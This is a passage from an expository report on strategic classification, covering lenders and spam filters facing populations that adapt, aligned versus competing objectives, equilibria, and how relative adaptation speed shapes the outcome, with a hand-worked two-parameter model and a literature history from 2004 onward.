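# Classifiers and Strategic Populations: Aligned and Competing Objectives, and the Effect of Who Adapts Faster

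## The classifier, the population and how their aims can relate

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories by their recorded features. In machine learning, a computer fits the rule to past cases with known outcomes, and the rule works on new cases to the extent that they resemble the old ones. When the cases are people who know something about the rule, they have reason to change whatever it measures, and new cases can stop resembling the old ones. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in the parents' home predicts a pupil's success quite well, but books are cheap, and parents who learn that the number counts can buy books that nobody reads.

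Strategic classification is the study of classifiers that sort people who change their features in response. These people are called the strategic population. The classifier's owner usually retrains it on the changed data, people respond to the new version, and the cycle repeats for many rounds. The outcome depends a good deal on whether the population's changes lower or raise the classifier's error, and on which side adapts faster.

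### A lender and its threshold

Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant's credit score, $z$, is at least $x$. Some applicants would repay (label 1) and others would not (label 0), but the lender cannot see the label when it decides. The threshold $x$ is the classifier's parameter, the number that training adjusts. Real classifiers have many parameters and use many features, so $x$ and $z$ can also be lists of numbers.

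The loss is the quantity that training tries to make small. The simplest loss is the share of wrong decisions, with an approved defaulter and a rejected repayer counting equally. It is awkward in one respect: a tiny change in the threshold usually alters nobody's decision, so the count gives no hint of which way to move. Models therefore often replace the hard cut-off with a probability of approval,

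$$q(z,x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(z-x)}},$$

which equals one half at the threshold and rises with the score, more steeply for larger $a$. In their simulations, Conger, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows*, use a loss of $-\log(1-q)$ for a person with label 0 and $-\log q$ for a person with label 1. With $a=2$, an applicant one point above the threshold has an 88 percent chance of approval. The loss on that applicant is about 2.13 if he would default and 0.13 if he would repay.

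The distribution $\rho$ describes the population by how many people have each score, regardless of who they are. It changes shape as people change their scores. The lender's loss $L(\rho,x)$ is an average over $\rho$.

Changing a score takes money or effort. An applicant might open or close credit cards, or pay down a balance earlier than he otherwise would. Hardt and colleagues represent this with a function that gives the cost of moving from one set of features to another, and the standard set-up has hardly changed since. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), users still modify their features when doing so secures a positive prediction and is worth the cost. In models of whole distributions, the cost instead depends on the population's distance from a reference distribution, often the one it started from. This report writes either kind of cost as $C(\rho)$.

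Most of these models also assume that raising a score doesn't change the applicant's label, so the applicant looks better but is no more likely to repay. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) drops that assumption. It lets unqualified applicants choose between faking, which is easy, and real improvement, which is harder but makes them able to repay.

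Neither side has to find its best choice at once. In gradient descent the lender computes the slope of the loss at the present threshold and takes a small step downhill,

$$x \leftarrow x-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Gradient ascent has a plus sign and goes uphill. When one side descends a function while the other ascends it, the combined process is gradient descent-ascent.

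### The sign convention

The lender always minimises $L(\rho,x)$. What varies is the population's objective:

- With **aligned objectives** (also "cooperative"), the population minimises $L(\rho,x)+C(\rho)$. Its movement lowers the same misclassification loss that the lender is lowering.
- With **competing objectives** (also "competitive"), the population minimises $-L(\rho,x)+C(\rho)$. It gains from wrong decisions, and its movement raises the lender's loss.

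The cost has a plus sign in both lines because changing one's features is never a benefit in itself. Minimising $-L+C$ is the same as maximising $L-C$, and many papers write the competing case the second way. Later models combine the loss and both sides' costs into a single function, the energy, whose gradients determine how the classifier and the population change.

The definition does not depend on honesty. An applicant who inflates his income to get a loan that he will repay lowers the lender's loss.

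### Two kinds of applicant in one pool

Nearly everyone who applies for a loan wants it, but a good part of them are not the lender's opponents, because the lender also wants to approve applicants who would repay. Suppose two applicants have a score of 640, the threshold is 650, and only the first would repay. The lender rejects both, which is a mistake about the first. If both raise their scores to 650, the lender approves both, which corrects that mistake but creates a new one about the second.

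How a higher score affects the smooth loss depends on whether the applicant would repay. For an applicant who would default, the loss is $-\log(1-q)$. Its slope with respect to the score is $aq$, which is positive, so a higher score raises the loss. For one who would repay, the loss is $-\log q$ and the slope is $-a(1-q)$, which is negative, so a higher score lowers it.

| The applicant's aim | What this means for someone who would repay | What this means for someone who would not |
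|---|---|---|
| Approval | Approval | Approval |
| A wrong decision | Rejection | Approval |
| A correct decision | Approval | Rejection |

Loan applicants want approval, which is the correct decision for those who deserve the loan and an error for those who do not. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, give separate response rules for users who want approval, errors, or accurate predictions, as people want from a search engine. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, cover a similar range by giving each person a true label and a separate number for how much he prefers the positive label to the negative one, which is below zero if he prefers the negative label. Preferences differed in this way during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some people with paid leave wanted a test,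 while some without it preferred to avoid one for fear of losing income.

The distinction affects how hard it is to train a classifier. Sundaram and colleagues prove that there is an efficient way to fit a linear classifier to the training data when the cost of moving is the same from every starting point and every person with a negative label wants to be classified as positive more than any person with a positive label does. For general preferences, the same task is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known.

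Whether the applicants as a group raise or lower the lender's loss depends on which of them can reach the threshold. Suppose the chance of repayment rises with the score and passes one half at 650, so that 650 is the best threshold for people who do not react. Suppose also that applicants find it worthwhile to raise their scores by up to 20 points. Those between 630 and 650 are more likely to default than to repay. If there are thirty of them, eighteen of whom would default, the lender makes twelve errors when it rejects them all and eighteen when they all move up and are approved. But if an over-cautious lender had set the threshold at 680, the applicants able to reach it would mostly be repayers. With eighteen repayers and twelve defaulters, the same behaviour would cut the errors from eighteen to twelve. So a population that only wants approval can be on either side of the sign convention,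 depending on where the lender sets the threshold.

Papers have handled this mixture in different ways. Hardt and colleagues rejected the zero-sum games of earlier work, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, because a good college and a good student both benefit when the college admits the student. Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Coupled Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Min-Max and Cooperative Games*, instead separate the groups. In their loan simulation only the ineligible applicants alter their features, so it is correct to model everyone who moves as competing with the classifier. This makes the simulation less realistic. As Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, creditworthy Americans also open credit lines on a schedule to improve their scores, and some may have good reason to. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation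 Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) treats such changes as a possible remedy for people who think an institution has decided wrongly about them.

### Best responses, equilibria and speed

A **best response** is one side's optimal choice when the other side's choice is held fixed. An applicant up to 20 points below the threshold should raise their score exactly to the threshold, because going higher takes more effort and brings no further benefit. All other applicants should leave their scores unchanged. The lender's best response is the threshold that produces the fewest errors on the scores it now sees.

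A **Nash equilibrium** is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. In the example, a threshold of 670 is part of one. Applicants whose original scores were between 650 and 670 have moved up to 670, while for those below 650 the move takes more effort than it is worth. The lender now separates the two groups as well as it ever could, and no other threshold would do better on the data it sees. But deserving applicants may have to raise their scores by up to 20 points to get a decision they would have received without any effort if nobody had gamed the score.

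A **Stackelberg equilibrium** is the outcome when a leader chooses first, anticipating the follower's best response. A lender is the leader if it knows about the 20 points and announces 670 from the start. Hardt and colleagues defined strategic classification this way, with the classifier's designer ("Jury") as leader and the person classified ("Contestant") as follower. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still uses this definition. In the lender example, the two kinds of equilibrium have the same threshold, but this is not true in general.

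**Timescale separation** means that one side adapts so much faster than the other that it is always at its best response when the slower side moves. If the lender revises its threshold once a year and applicants adjust within weeks, applicants have finished reacting before each revision. This is the fast-population limit. If the lender refits every night and applicants need months to build a credit history, they always face a threshold that is already optimal for their current scores. This is the fast-classifier limit. Both cases also occur outside lending. Conger and colleagues (2024) observe that many government policies change more slowly than the people subject to them, whereas advertising algorithms can change faster than users' habits.

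Between the limits, one can vary the ratio of speeds. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the ascending side a step of $\eta$ and the descending side a step of $\eta/\gamma$. For small $\eta$ this is essentially $\gamma$ steps of ascent for each step of descent, so a large $\gamma$ describes a lender much slower than its applicants. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that a much slower player is in a leader's position, because it has to choose expecting the faster one to react optimally.

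### Why the order of moves can matter

With competing objectives, both sides can be treated as acting on one function, $F(\rho,x)=L(\rho,x)-C(\rho)$, which the population maximises and the lender minimises. The cost $C(\rho)$ does not depend on $x$, so subtracting it does not change the lender's best response. It can change the choice of a lender that leads, because the threshold then affects how much applicants spend, and a lender that minimises $F$ counts that spending in its own favour, while one that minimises $L$ alone does not. In a **min-max problem**, one side chooses first and tries to make the other side's best reply as harmless as possible. Here the lender picks the threshold that minimises the largest $F$ applicants can reach, and the resulting value is $\min_x\max_\rho F$. If the population has to commit first, the value is $\max_\rho\min_x F$.

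The second value never exceeds the first. For any particular $\rho'$ and $x'$,

$$\min_x F(\rho',x)\;\le\;F(\rho',x')\;\le\;\max_\rho F(\rho,x').$$

The left end does not depend on $x'$ and the right end does not depend on $\rho'$, so one may choose $\rho'$ to make the left end as large as possible and $x'$ to make the right end as small as possible, which gives

$$\max_\rho\min_x F\;\le\;\min_x\max_\rho F.$$

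In a contest over a single function, then, moving second is never a disadvantage.

The two values are equal, provided that the outer maximum and minimum are attained, exactly when $F$ has a **saddle point**. This is a pair $(\rho^*,x^*)$ with

$$F(\rho,x^*)\le F(\rho^*,x^*)\le F(\rho^*,x)\quad\text{for all }\rho\text{ and }x,$$

or in other words a Nash equilibrium of the min-max problem: applicants cannot raise $F$ by changing their scores alone, and the lender cannot lower it by changing the threshold alone. At such a pair $\min_x\max_\rho F$ is at most $F(\rho^*,x^*)$ and $\max_\rho\min_x F$ is at least that, which reverses the inequality. A theorem that Maurice Sion published in 1958 supplies the usual sufficient condition. Equality holds if $F$ is continuous, convex in the minimiser's variable (curving upward, like a bowl) and concave in the maximiser's, on convex sets of which at least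 one is compact.

Without such a condition there can be a gap. Suppose the lender has time to verify either the payslip or the bank statement, and an applicant who would default can forge one of them. Forging is free, and the loss is 1 if the forgery gets through and 0 otherwise. If the lender announces its check first, the applicant forges the other document and the loss is 1. If the applicant commits first and the lender can see which document people are forging, the loss is 0. No pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, since one side always wants to switch. If both may choose by tossing a coin, the expected loss is one half in either order. Smoothness alone does not close the gap. Jin and colleagues give the function $\sin(x+y)$, which has no Nash equilibrium in fixed choices; its min-max value is 1 and its max-min value is $-1$.

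Zrnic and colleagues caution that strategic classification is typically not zero-sum, as the mixed pool of applicants suggests, so this inequality alone is not enough to determine whether a real lender should lead or follow. When the objectives are fully aligned, the order hardly matters. If both sides minimize the same function, the leader can bring about its lowest value whichever side leads, because $\min_x\min_\rho$ and $\min_\rho\min_x$ are equal. If the two sides improve the function in small steps, however, they may still end at a pair of choices that neither can improve alone, even though a better pair exists.

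## A two-number model worked by hand

The effects of order and speed are easiest to follow when each side chooses a single number. The model in this section is an illustration, not a published result, and readers can check every figure by hand.

Suppose a lender's scoring rule uses one feature that applicants can inflate, such as the number of credit cards they hold. Let $x$ be the weight the lender gives to this feature, and $z$ the amount by which applicants have inflated it. If nobody inflates anything, the best weight is 1. The lender minimises

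$$czx+\frac b2(x-1)^2 .$$

The first term is the damage from inflation, which grows with the amount of inflation and with the weight the rule puts on it. The second is the accuracy the lender loses by moving away from a weight of 1. The coupling $c$ is how strongly each side's choice affects the other's.

With competing objectives, the applicants maximise $czx-\frac a2z^2$, which is the lender's loss from inflation minus their own effort. With aligned objectives, they minimise the sum of the two, $czx+\frac a2z^2$. Their best $z$ is then negative, which one can read as removing errors from their records so that the lender can learn more from the feature.

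### The equations of motion

Suppose both sides adjust gradually, each following the slope of its own objective while treating the other's number as fixed. With a dot for the rate of change over time, the lender moves according to

$$\dot x=-cz-b(x-1),$$

and the applicants according to

$$\dot z=cx-az\ \ \text{(competing)}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \dot z=-cx-az\ \ \text{(aligned)}.$$

Movement stops where both rates are zero. For $a=b=1$, this point is $x=1/(1+c^2)$, $z=c/(1+c^2)$ in the competing case. In the aligned case, it is $x=1/(1-c^2)$, $z=-c/(1-c^2)$, provided $c$ is not 1.

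Whether the two sides ever get to the rest point depends on what happens to small departures from it. Let $u$ be the distance of $z$ from its resting value and $v$ the distance of $x$ from its own. The constants drop out, and for $a=b=1$ the competing equations become

$$\dot u=-u+cv,\qquad \dot v=-cu-v .$$

The eigenvalues of such a system are the numbers $\lambda$ for which it has solutions proportional to $e^{\lambda t}$. Deviations from the rest point shrink if the real part is negative and grow if it is positive. A nonzero imaginary part makes the path circle the rest point. Here the eigenvalues satisfy $(\lambda+1)^2=-c^2$, so $\lambda=-1\pm ci$. The real part is $-1$ whatever the coupling, so the process always settles, and it spirals toward the rest point when $c\neq 0$.

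At $c=2$ one full turn takes $\pi$ units of time, during which the distance to the rest point shrinks by a factor of about 23, so the spiral is hardly visible. At $c=20$ a turn takes a tenth as long, and the distance shrinks by only about 27 percent. The lender's weight would then swing up and down many times before settling, but the swings would fade at the same rate per unit of time as at $c=2$.

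In the aligned case the equations are $\dot u=-u-cv$ and $\dot v=-cu-v$. Adding and subtracting them gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(u+v)=-(1+c)(u+v),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(u-v)=-(1-c)(u-v),$$

so the eigenvalues are $-1-c$ and $-1+c$. Both are real, and nothing spirals. When $c$ is below 1 the process settles: at $c=\tfrac12$ the lender's weight rises from 1 to $4/3$ and the applicants move to $z=-2/3$. When $c$ is above 1, the difference $u-v$ grows without limit.

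### Why strong coupling is harmless in one case only

The squared distance from the rest point, $u^2+v^2$, shows where the contrast comes from. Half its rate of change is

$$-au^2-bv^2\ \ \text{(competing)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad -au^2-bv^2-2cuv\ \ \text{(aligned)}.$$

With competing objectives, the coupling adds $cuv$ through the applicants' movement and subtracts the same amount through the lender's, so it can turn the path around the rest point but cannot push the path away from it. In the loan example, any departure from the rest point triggers a response that opposes it. When applicants inflate more, the lender lowers the weight, which makes inflation less worthwhile, so applicants inflate less.

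With aligned objectives, the two contributions have the same sign, so they add up. Cleaner records lead the lender to rely on the feature more, which gives applicants more reason to clean their records. The costs $a$ and $b$ pull both sides back towards where they started, but once $c$ exceeds 1, this reinforcement outweighs them. Starting from $x=1$ and $z=0$ with $c=2$, the weight keeps rising and the inflation keeps falling indefinitely.

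The runaway occurs partly because the formula is so simple. The term $czx$ can decrease without limit, whereas a real classification loss, such as the logarithmic loss from the loan example, never falls below zero. With such a loss, the two sides would move away from the unstable point and settle somewhere else. Both sides keep improving their objectives during the runaway, so instability isn't necessarily bad for them.

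This pattern holds well beyond the loan example. In *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020) analysed all two-player games in which each player controls one number and follows the slope of its own objective. They split the interaction into a rotational part, the only part present in a zero-sum game, and a symmetric part, the only part present when both players in effect descend the same function. Increasing the rotational part helps stability, and increasing the symmetric part hurts it.

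Conger and colleagues (2024) prove convergence for whole distributions instead of single numbers, at rates that agree with the model. In the competing case, their guaranteed rate depends on each side's own curvature but not on the coupling, and it equals 1 when $a=b=1$. In the aligned case, the coupling lowers the rate and their formula gives $1-c$, although their theorem also requires an interaction term that is never negative, and $czx$ can be negative.

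### Changing the lender's speed

Now multiply the lender's rate of change by $s$, so that it adapts $s$ times as fast as before while the applicants keep their pace. In the competing case with $a=b=1$ and $c=2$, the eigenvalues solve

$$\lambda^2+(1+s)\lambda+5s=0 .$$

The eigenvalues are complex, and the path spirals, when $(1+s)^2<20s$, or $s^2-18s+1<0$. The boundaries are $9\pm4\sqrt5$, about 0.056 and 17.9. These are reciprocals, so the spiral disappears once either side is about eighteen times as fast as the other. Between the boundaries, both sides keep overshooting because each responds to a position the other is already leaving. Outside them, the fast side keeps up and the slow side approaches its resting value without circling.

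In the fast-classifier limit the lender is always at its best response, $x=1-cz/b$. Putting this into the applicants' equation gives

$$\dot z=c-\Big(a+\frac{c^2}{b}\Big)z ,$$

so they converge at rate $a+c^2/b$, which is 5 in the example. In the fast-population limit the applicants are always at $z=cx/a$, and the lender converges at rate $b+c^2/a$, also 5, measured on the lender's own clock. The limits are good approximations at finite speeds: for $s=100$ the slower eigenvalue is $-5.22$.

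The rate is higher than the 1 each side would have alone, because the fast side's reaction adds a restoring force. When applicants inflate more, the lender immediately cuts the weight, and the return on inflation falls by $c^2/b$ times the increase. In the aligned case this term changes sign, and the slow applicants' rate is $a-c^2/b$. With $c=2$ that is $-3$, so they move away from the rest point, and faster than if the lender were equally slow. Changing $s$ cannot make the rest point stable, because the product of the two eigenvalues is $s(ab-c^2)$, which is negative at any speed when $c^2$ exceeds $ab$.

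### When both sides jump

In both limits one side still moves gradually, and the competing process needs that gradual movement to settle. Suppose instead that the lender and the applicants take turns, with the lender retraining fully and the applicants responding fully. At $c=2$ the applicants go to $z=2x$ and the lender then goes to $1-2z=1-4x$. Starting from 0.3, the lender's weight goes to $-0.2$, then $1.8$, then $-6.2$. Its distance from the resting value of 0.2 quadruples every round.

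In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call this procedure repeated risk minimisation and prove that it converges when the data react weakly enough to the classifier. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* writes the condition as $\rho=L\beta/\alpha<1$, where $L$ is the sensitivity of the data to the classifier, $\beta$ bounds how quickly the slope of the loss changes, and $\alpha$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The two-number model with $c=2$ has $L=2$, $\beta=2$ and $\alpha=1$, so $\rho=4$ and the guarantee does not apply. The same paper proves that with many parameters, finding even an approximate resting classifier can be as hard as finding Nash equilibria in general games as soon as $\rho$ is slightly above 1. In the two-number model, finding the resting classifier only requires solving two linear equations.

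With full jumps, each round multiplies the distance from the resting point by $-c^2/(ab)$ in the competing case and by $+c^2/(ab)$ in the aligned case, so both diverge when $c^2$ exceeds $ab$. Smaller steps can restore convergence only in the competing case. If the lender moves a fraction $\theta$ of the way to its best response each round, the factor at $c=2$ becomes $1-5\theta$, so the process converges for any positive $\theta$ below 0.4, and $\theta=0.2$ brings the lender to the resting weight in one round. In the aligned case the factor is $1+3\theta$, which exceeds 1 for any positive $\theta$. The statement that competing objectives "always settle" in this model therefore applies to gradual adjustment, and can fail if the lender retrains from scratch between full reactions.

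### Three outcomes with competing objectives

The rest point of the competing dynamics is a Nash equilibrium. It is also the saddle point of the function that contains the coupling and both sides' costs,

$$F(z,x)=czx-\frac a2z^2+\frac b2(x-1)^2 ,$$

which the applicants raise and the lender lowers. At $c=2$ it lies at $x=1/5$, $z=2/5$.

A lender that anticipates the applicants' response, $z=2x$, minimises $4x^2+\tfrac12(x-1)^2$. The slope of that expression is $9x-1$, which is zero at the best weight, $x=1/9$. Applicants who lead anticipate the lender's response, $x=1-2z$. Their payoff becomes $2z-\tfrac92z^2$, and they choose $z=2/9$.

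| Outcome at $a=b=1$, $c=2$ | Weight $x$ | Inflation $z$ | Classifier's loss | Population's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle point | 1/5 | 2/5 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Classifier leads and anticipates | 1/9 | 2/9 | 0.444 | 0.025 |
| Population leads and anticipates | 5/9 | 2/9 | 0.346 | 0.222 |

Both sides do best when the population leads. At the saddle point, applicants inflate a useful feature so heavily that the lender removes most of its weight, and lost accuracy accounts for 0.32 of the lender's loss of 0.48. Applicants who look ahead inflate less, because they foresee that inflation would reduce the weight that makes it worthwhile. The lender then keeps a weight of $5/9$. Its direct damage rises from 0.16 to 0.247, but its loss from reduced accuracy falls to 0.099. When the lender leads, it gets the same restraint from applicants by giving the feature very little weight, so it loses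 0.395 in accuracy and applicants gain almost nothing.

The ranking holds for any positive $a$, $b$ and $c$, not just $c=2$. Let $w=c^2/(2c^2+ab)$. The lender's loss is $bw$ if it leads and $b(w-w^2/2)$ if the applicants lead, so the lender always prefers to follow. Zrnic and colleagues note that in richer problems either side may prefer either role. But they prove for a linear-regression model that both sides strictly prefer the population to lead if people can move their features far enough.

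The ranking depends on what each side ignores. The applicants' payoff leaves out the accuracy the lender gives up, and the lender's loss leaves out what applicants spend on inflation. As with the lender's threshold earlier, an omission changes a side's choice only when that side leads. If the applicants counted the lender's lost accuracy as a gain, they would return to $z=2/5$ when leading, and if the lender counted the applicants' spending as a gain, it would lead with $x=1/5$. All three rows of the table would then be the same. This agrees with a general observation in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) that local Nash and local Stackelberg equilibria coincide in zero-sum games with a convex-concave structure.

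### Slowness and foresight

It is tempting to think that a slow lender facing fast applicants automatically becomes the leader in the second row. It does not, if it only follows its current slope. With the applicants always at $z=2x$, such a lender moves according to

$$\dot x=-(2z+x-1)=-(5x-1),$$

and stops at $1/5$, the saddle point. A lender that anticipates moves according to $\dot x=-(9x-1)$ and stops at $1/9$. The difference of $4x$ is the effect of the weight on the loss by way of the applicants' response.

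In calculus terms, the first lender uses the partial derivative of its loss, which holds $z$ fixed, and the second uses the total derivative,

$$\frac{dL}{dx}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\,\frac{dz}{dx}.$$

At the saddle point the partial derivative is zero, so the first lender has no reason to move. But the total derivative there is 0.8, so a slightly lower weight would reduce the loss once the applicants had reacted. Similarly, slow applicants who follow their current slope while the lender refits at once end at $z=2/5$. They reach the more profitable $z=2/9$ only if they anticipate the refitting. Fiez and colleagues therefore distinguish gradient play at very different speeds from learning to lead, in which the leader's update uses the total derivative.

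Simulations of whole distributions support this. Conger and colleagues (2023) let a population and a loan-style classifier compete, once with the population nearly best-responding and once with the classifier best-responding. Both runs reached the same final state by different paths. In another run they fixed the classifier at 2.2 instead of the 1.5 that minimised its initial loss. Its loss started higher than that of a classifier trained by gradient descent and finished lower. The two-number lender can also benefit from fixing its weight early. If it sets the weight at $1/9$ before any applicant has inflated anything, its initial loss is 0.395, when a weight of 1 would have given zero loss. Once the applicants have responded, its loss is 0.444, which is still below the 0.48 that patient retraining ends with.

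Perdomo and colleagues give a one-number example of the same gap. A model's published score is $\theta$, and the true strength of the relation being predicted is $\mu+\varepsilon\theta$, so the prediction partly brings itself about. Retraining sets $\theta$ to the last observed strength and converges to $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$. This score is performatively stable, meaning that it is optimal for the data it produces. The score with the lowest loss, once its own effect is counted, is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$, the stable score is 0.25 and the lowest-loss score is 0.333. Their expected squared errors are 0.1875 and 0.1833, so ignoring the score's effect on the data raises the error only slightly here.

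A lender can account for the applicants' response rule without knowing it. It can change the weight slightly, wait for the applicants to react, and then measure its loss. Zrnic and colleagues' result that the slower side becomes the leader assumes that this side learns from losses measured after the other side has reacted.

In *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium*, Ratto, Williams and colleagues (2026) show that the equilibrium the players approach depends on whether the follower has time to respond to the leader. In their algorithm, each player keeps its number oscillating slightly and uses the changes in its own cost to infer which direction lowers it. If the leader's oscillation is too quick for the follower to respond to, the leader in effect measures the partial derivative of its cost, and the players approach the Nash equilibrium. If the follower adapts much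 faster than the leader oscillates, the cost changes the leader measures include the follower's response, and the same equations lead to the Stackelberg equilibrium. In their quadratic example, the first setting takes the players close to $(0.6,-0.3)$ and the second close to $(0.333,-0.833)$, with the leader's number first. The leader's cost is $-0.18$ at the first point and $-0.5$ at the second.

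### When the costs change sign

So far $a$ and $b$ have been positive, so moving away from the starting point gets steadily harder. Near a rest point of a more complicated problem, the curvature can have the opposite sign. For example, inflating a record may get easier with practice.

Speed can then determine whether the process settles. With $a=-1$, $b=2$ and $c=2$, the rest point is not a Nash equilibrium, because the applicants would gain by moving in either direction if the lender did not move. The competing dynamics still settle there if $s$ is above one half, because the lender reacts quickly enough to remove the gain, but they move away if $s$ is below one half. Chasnov and colleagues prove that, in games with one number per side, any stable rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium becomes unstable at some ratio of speeds. A Nash equilibrium that is stable at one ratio is stable at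 all of them.

With $a=b=-1$, no ratio of adaptation speeds makes the rest point stable. At equal speeds the eigenvalues are $1\pm ci$, and the competing dynamics spiral outward. The coupling still cancels out of the rate of change of the squared distance, but the remaining terms, proportional to $u^2+v^2$, are now positive. At $c=2$, each turn multiplies the two sides' distance from the rest point by about 23. In this linear model the spiral grows forever, but if the costs become positive again further out, it can close into a permanent cycle.

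## 2004 to 2021: from a fixed order of play to one set by speed

Permanent cycles appeared in one of the first models of a classifier facing a strategic population, a study of spam filters called *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004). Spammers evade a filter by adding harmless words to their messages or breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. Email providers then adjust the filter, and spammers look for new tricks.

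### Spammers and filters

In the game that Dalvi and colleagues set up, the provider starts with an ordinary filter trained on mail that nobody has manipulated. The spammer knows this filter exactly. For each message he finds the cheapest set of changes that would get it through, and he makes them if they cost less than delivery is worth. The provider then replaces the filter with one that takes the spammer's plan into account. For an incoming message $x'$, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam that the spammer would have turned into $x'$:

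$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam}),$$

where $A(x)$ is the disguised version of $x$. The provider therefore has the last move, and the spammer does not expect it.

One test used 2,412 ordinary messages and 481 spam messages, and a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each spam message. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the manipulation and all 481 after it. The filter that anticipated the manipulation missed 93. Its false alarms fell from two to none because the spammer now rarely sent anything undisguised. A message that looked like plain spam was therefore more likely to be innocent. These figures are a best case, since the provider knew the spammer's costs and method exactly.

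When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep adapting, the provider's payoff alternated between two values. The spammer adds words typical of innocent mail. After retraining, the classifier treats those words as signs of spam, so he switches to others. After the next retraining, the dropped words look innocent again, and he returns to them. The two-number lender showed a similar pattern when both sides made full jumps, although the spammer's 20-word limit keeps his swings from growing indefinitely.

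Dalvi and colleagues proved that a Nash equilibrium always exists in the special case where every possible change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible. They left the general case open.

### Committing first or moving together

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, modeled a provider that commits to a filter and senders who then react to it. They mentioned earlier models in which the senders reveal how they will change their mail before the provider chooses a filter. They wrote that this order contradicts the intuition behind an adversarial problem.

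Their senders minimise a loss of their own plus the squared distance by which they move their messages. This loss need not be the negative of the provider's. For example, a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, which is a different aim from making the filter perform badly.

The provider's problem contains the senders' problem, and such nested problems are NP-hard even when every formula is linear. Brückner and Scheffer avoid the nesting by assuming that the feature space is unbounded and the senders' loss is smooth and convex. Each message then has exactly one best change, a shift along the filter's weight vector. Only the size of the shift is unknown, so the game reduces to one optimisation problem with one extra equation per message. A solution to that problem is a Stackelberg equilibrium, though standard software may find only a local solution.

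This theorem does not cover fully competing objectives, where the population's loss is the negative of the provider's. If one loss is convex, the other is concave, so both can be convex only if they are linear.

The following year, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, argued that a provider rarely discloses its filter in full, so they modeled both sides as moving at the same time. The solution to this game is a Nash equilibrium, which exists if both losses are smooth and convex, each side's penalty for large changes has a minimum curvature, and both sides choose from bounded convex sets.

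The equilibrium should also be unique, because if there are two and each side plays its part of a different one, both sides may do arbitrarily badly. The uniqueness theorem requires the two sides' losses to have the same curvature, and the product of the curvatures of their penalties to exceed a constant times $k^2$, where $k$ is half the largest absolute sum of the two losses' slopes. Weak penalties are enough when the slopes are nearly opposite, because they almost cancel, but slopes with the same sign add up and require stronger penalties. In the two-number model, the corresponding condition is $ab>c^2$ for aligned objectives, and there is no condition for competing ones.

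An earlier proof of uniqueness, which Brückner and Scheffer had published in 2009, was wrong. It split a matrix into two parts, showed that the eigenvalues of each part had positive real parts, and concluded that the same was true of their sum. Kanzow noticed that this does not follow. In

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\10&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&10\\10&2\end{pmatrix},$$

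both matrices on the left have only the eigenvalue 1, but their sum has the eigenvalues 12 and $-8$.

The data give little reason to prefer one order of moves over the other. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 old messages from each of four email collections and tested them on later mail. Their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5, so anticipating change helped. Against a filter from the simultaneous-move game, it won 16 comparisons and lost 14. The test could not have settled which order to assume, because the people who wrote the later emails had never faced any of these filters.

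Brückner and Scheffer also checked which messages senders change in their model. When the penalty for changes was small, senders added about 15 words to each spam message and removed about 18, but added and removed fewer than two in each legitimate one. The provider already wants to deliver legitimate mail, so its senders have little reason to change anything.

### Many people who each pay to move

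Hardt and colleagues kept the order in which the classifier's owner commits first, but replaced the single opponent with many people who each decide for themselves. Levanon and Rosenfeld write the standard version of this model as

$$x'=\arg\max_{x'}\;h(x')-c(x,x'),$$

where $x$ is a person's original features, $h$ is the classifier, with values of $1$ and $-1$, and $c$ is the cost of the change. A positive decision is worth 2 more than a negative one. If each point on a credit score costs 0.1, an applicant will therefore pay for at most 20 points, as in the earlier lender example.

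The owner has a sample of original features with their labels and looks for the classifier that makes the fewest errors after applicants have had the chance to change their features. Both sides know the cost function, but once the classifier is in use, only the applicants know their original features. If the owner knew them too, it could ignore any changes, and applicants would have no reason to make any.

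Time plays no part in this model. The owner works out the population's reaction in advance, and the population reacts fully and at once.

### Retraining until the data stop moving

An owner that doesn't know people's costs cannot work out the answer in advance, but it can retrain. Perdomo and colleagues studied retraining without specifying why the data change. They summarise the reaction in a distribution map $\mathcal D(\theta)$, which gives the data that appear after the owner deploys a classifier with parameters $\theta$. The loss that the owner then experiences is the performative risk,

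$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

The parameters appear twice, once in the data and once in the loss. A performatively optimal classifier minimises this expression as a whole. A performatively stable one, $\theta_{PS}$, minimises it only with the data held fixed at $\mathcal D(\theta_{PS})$:

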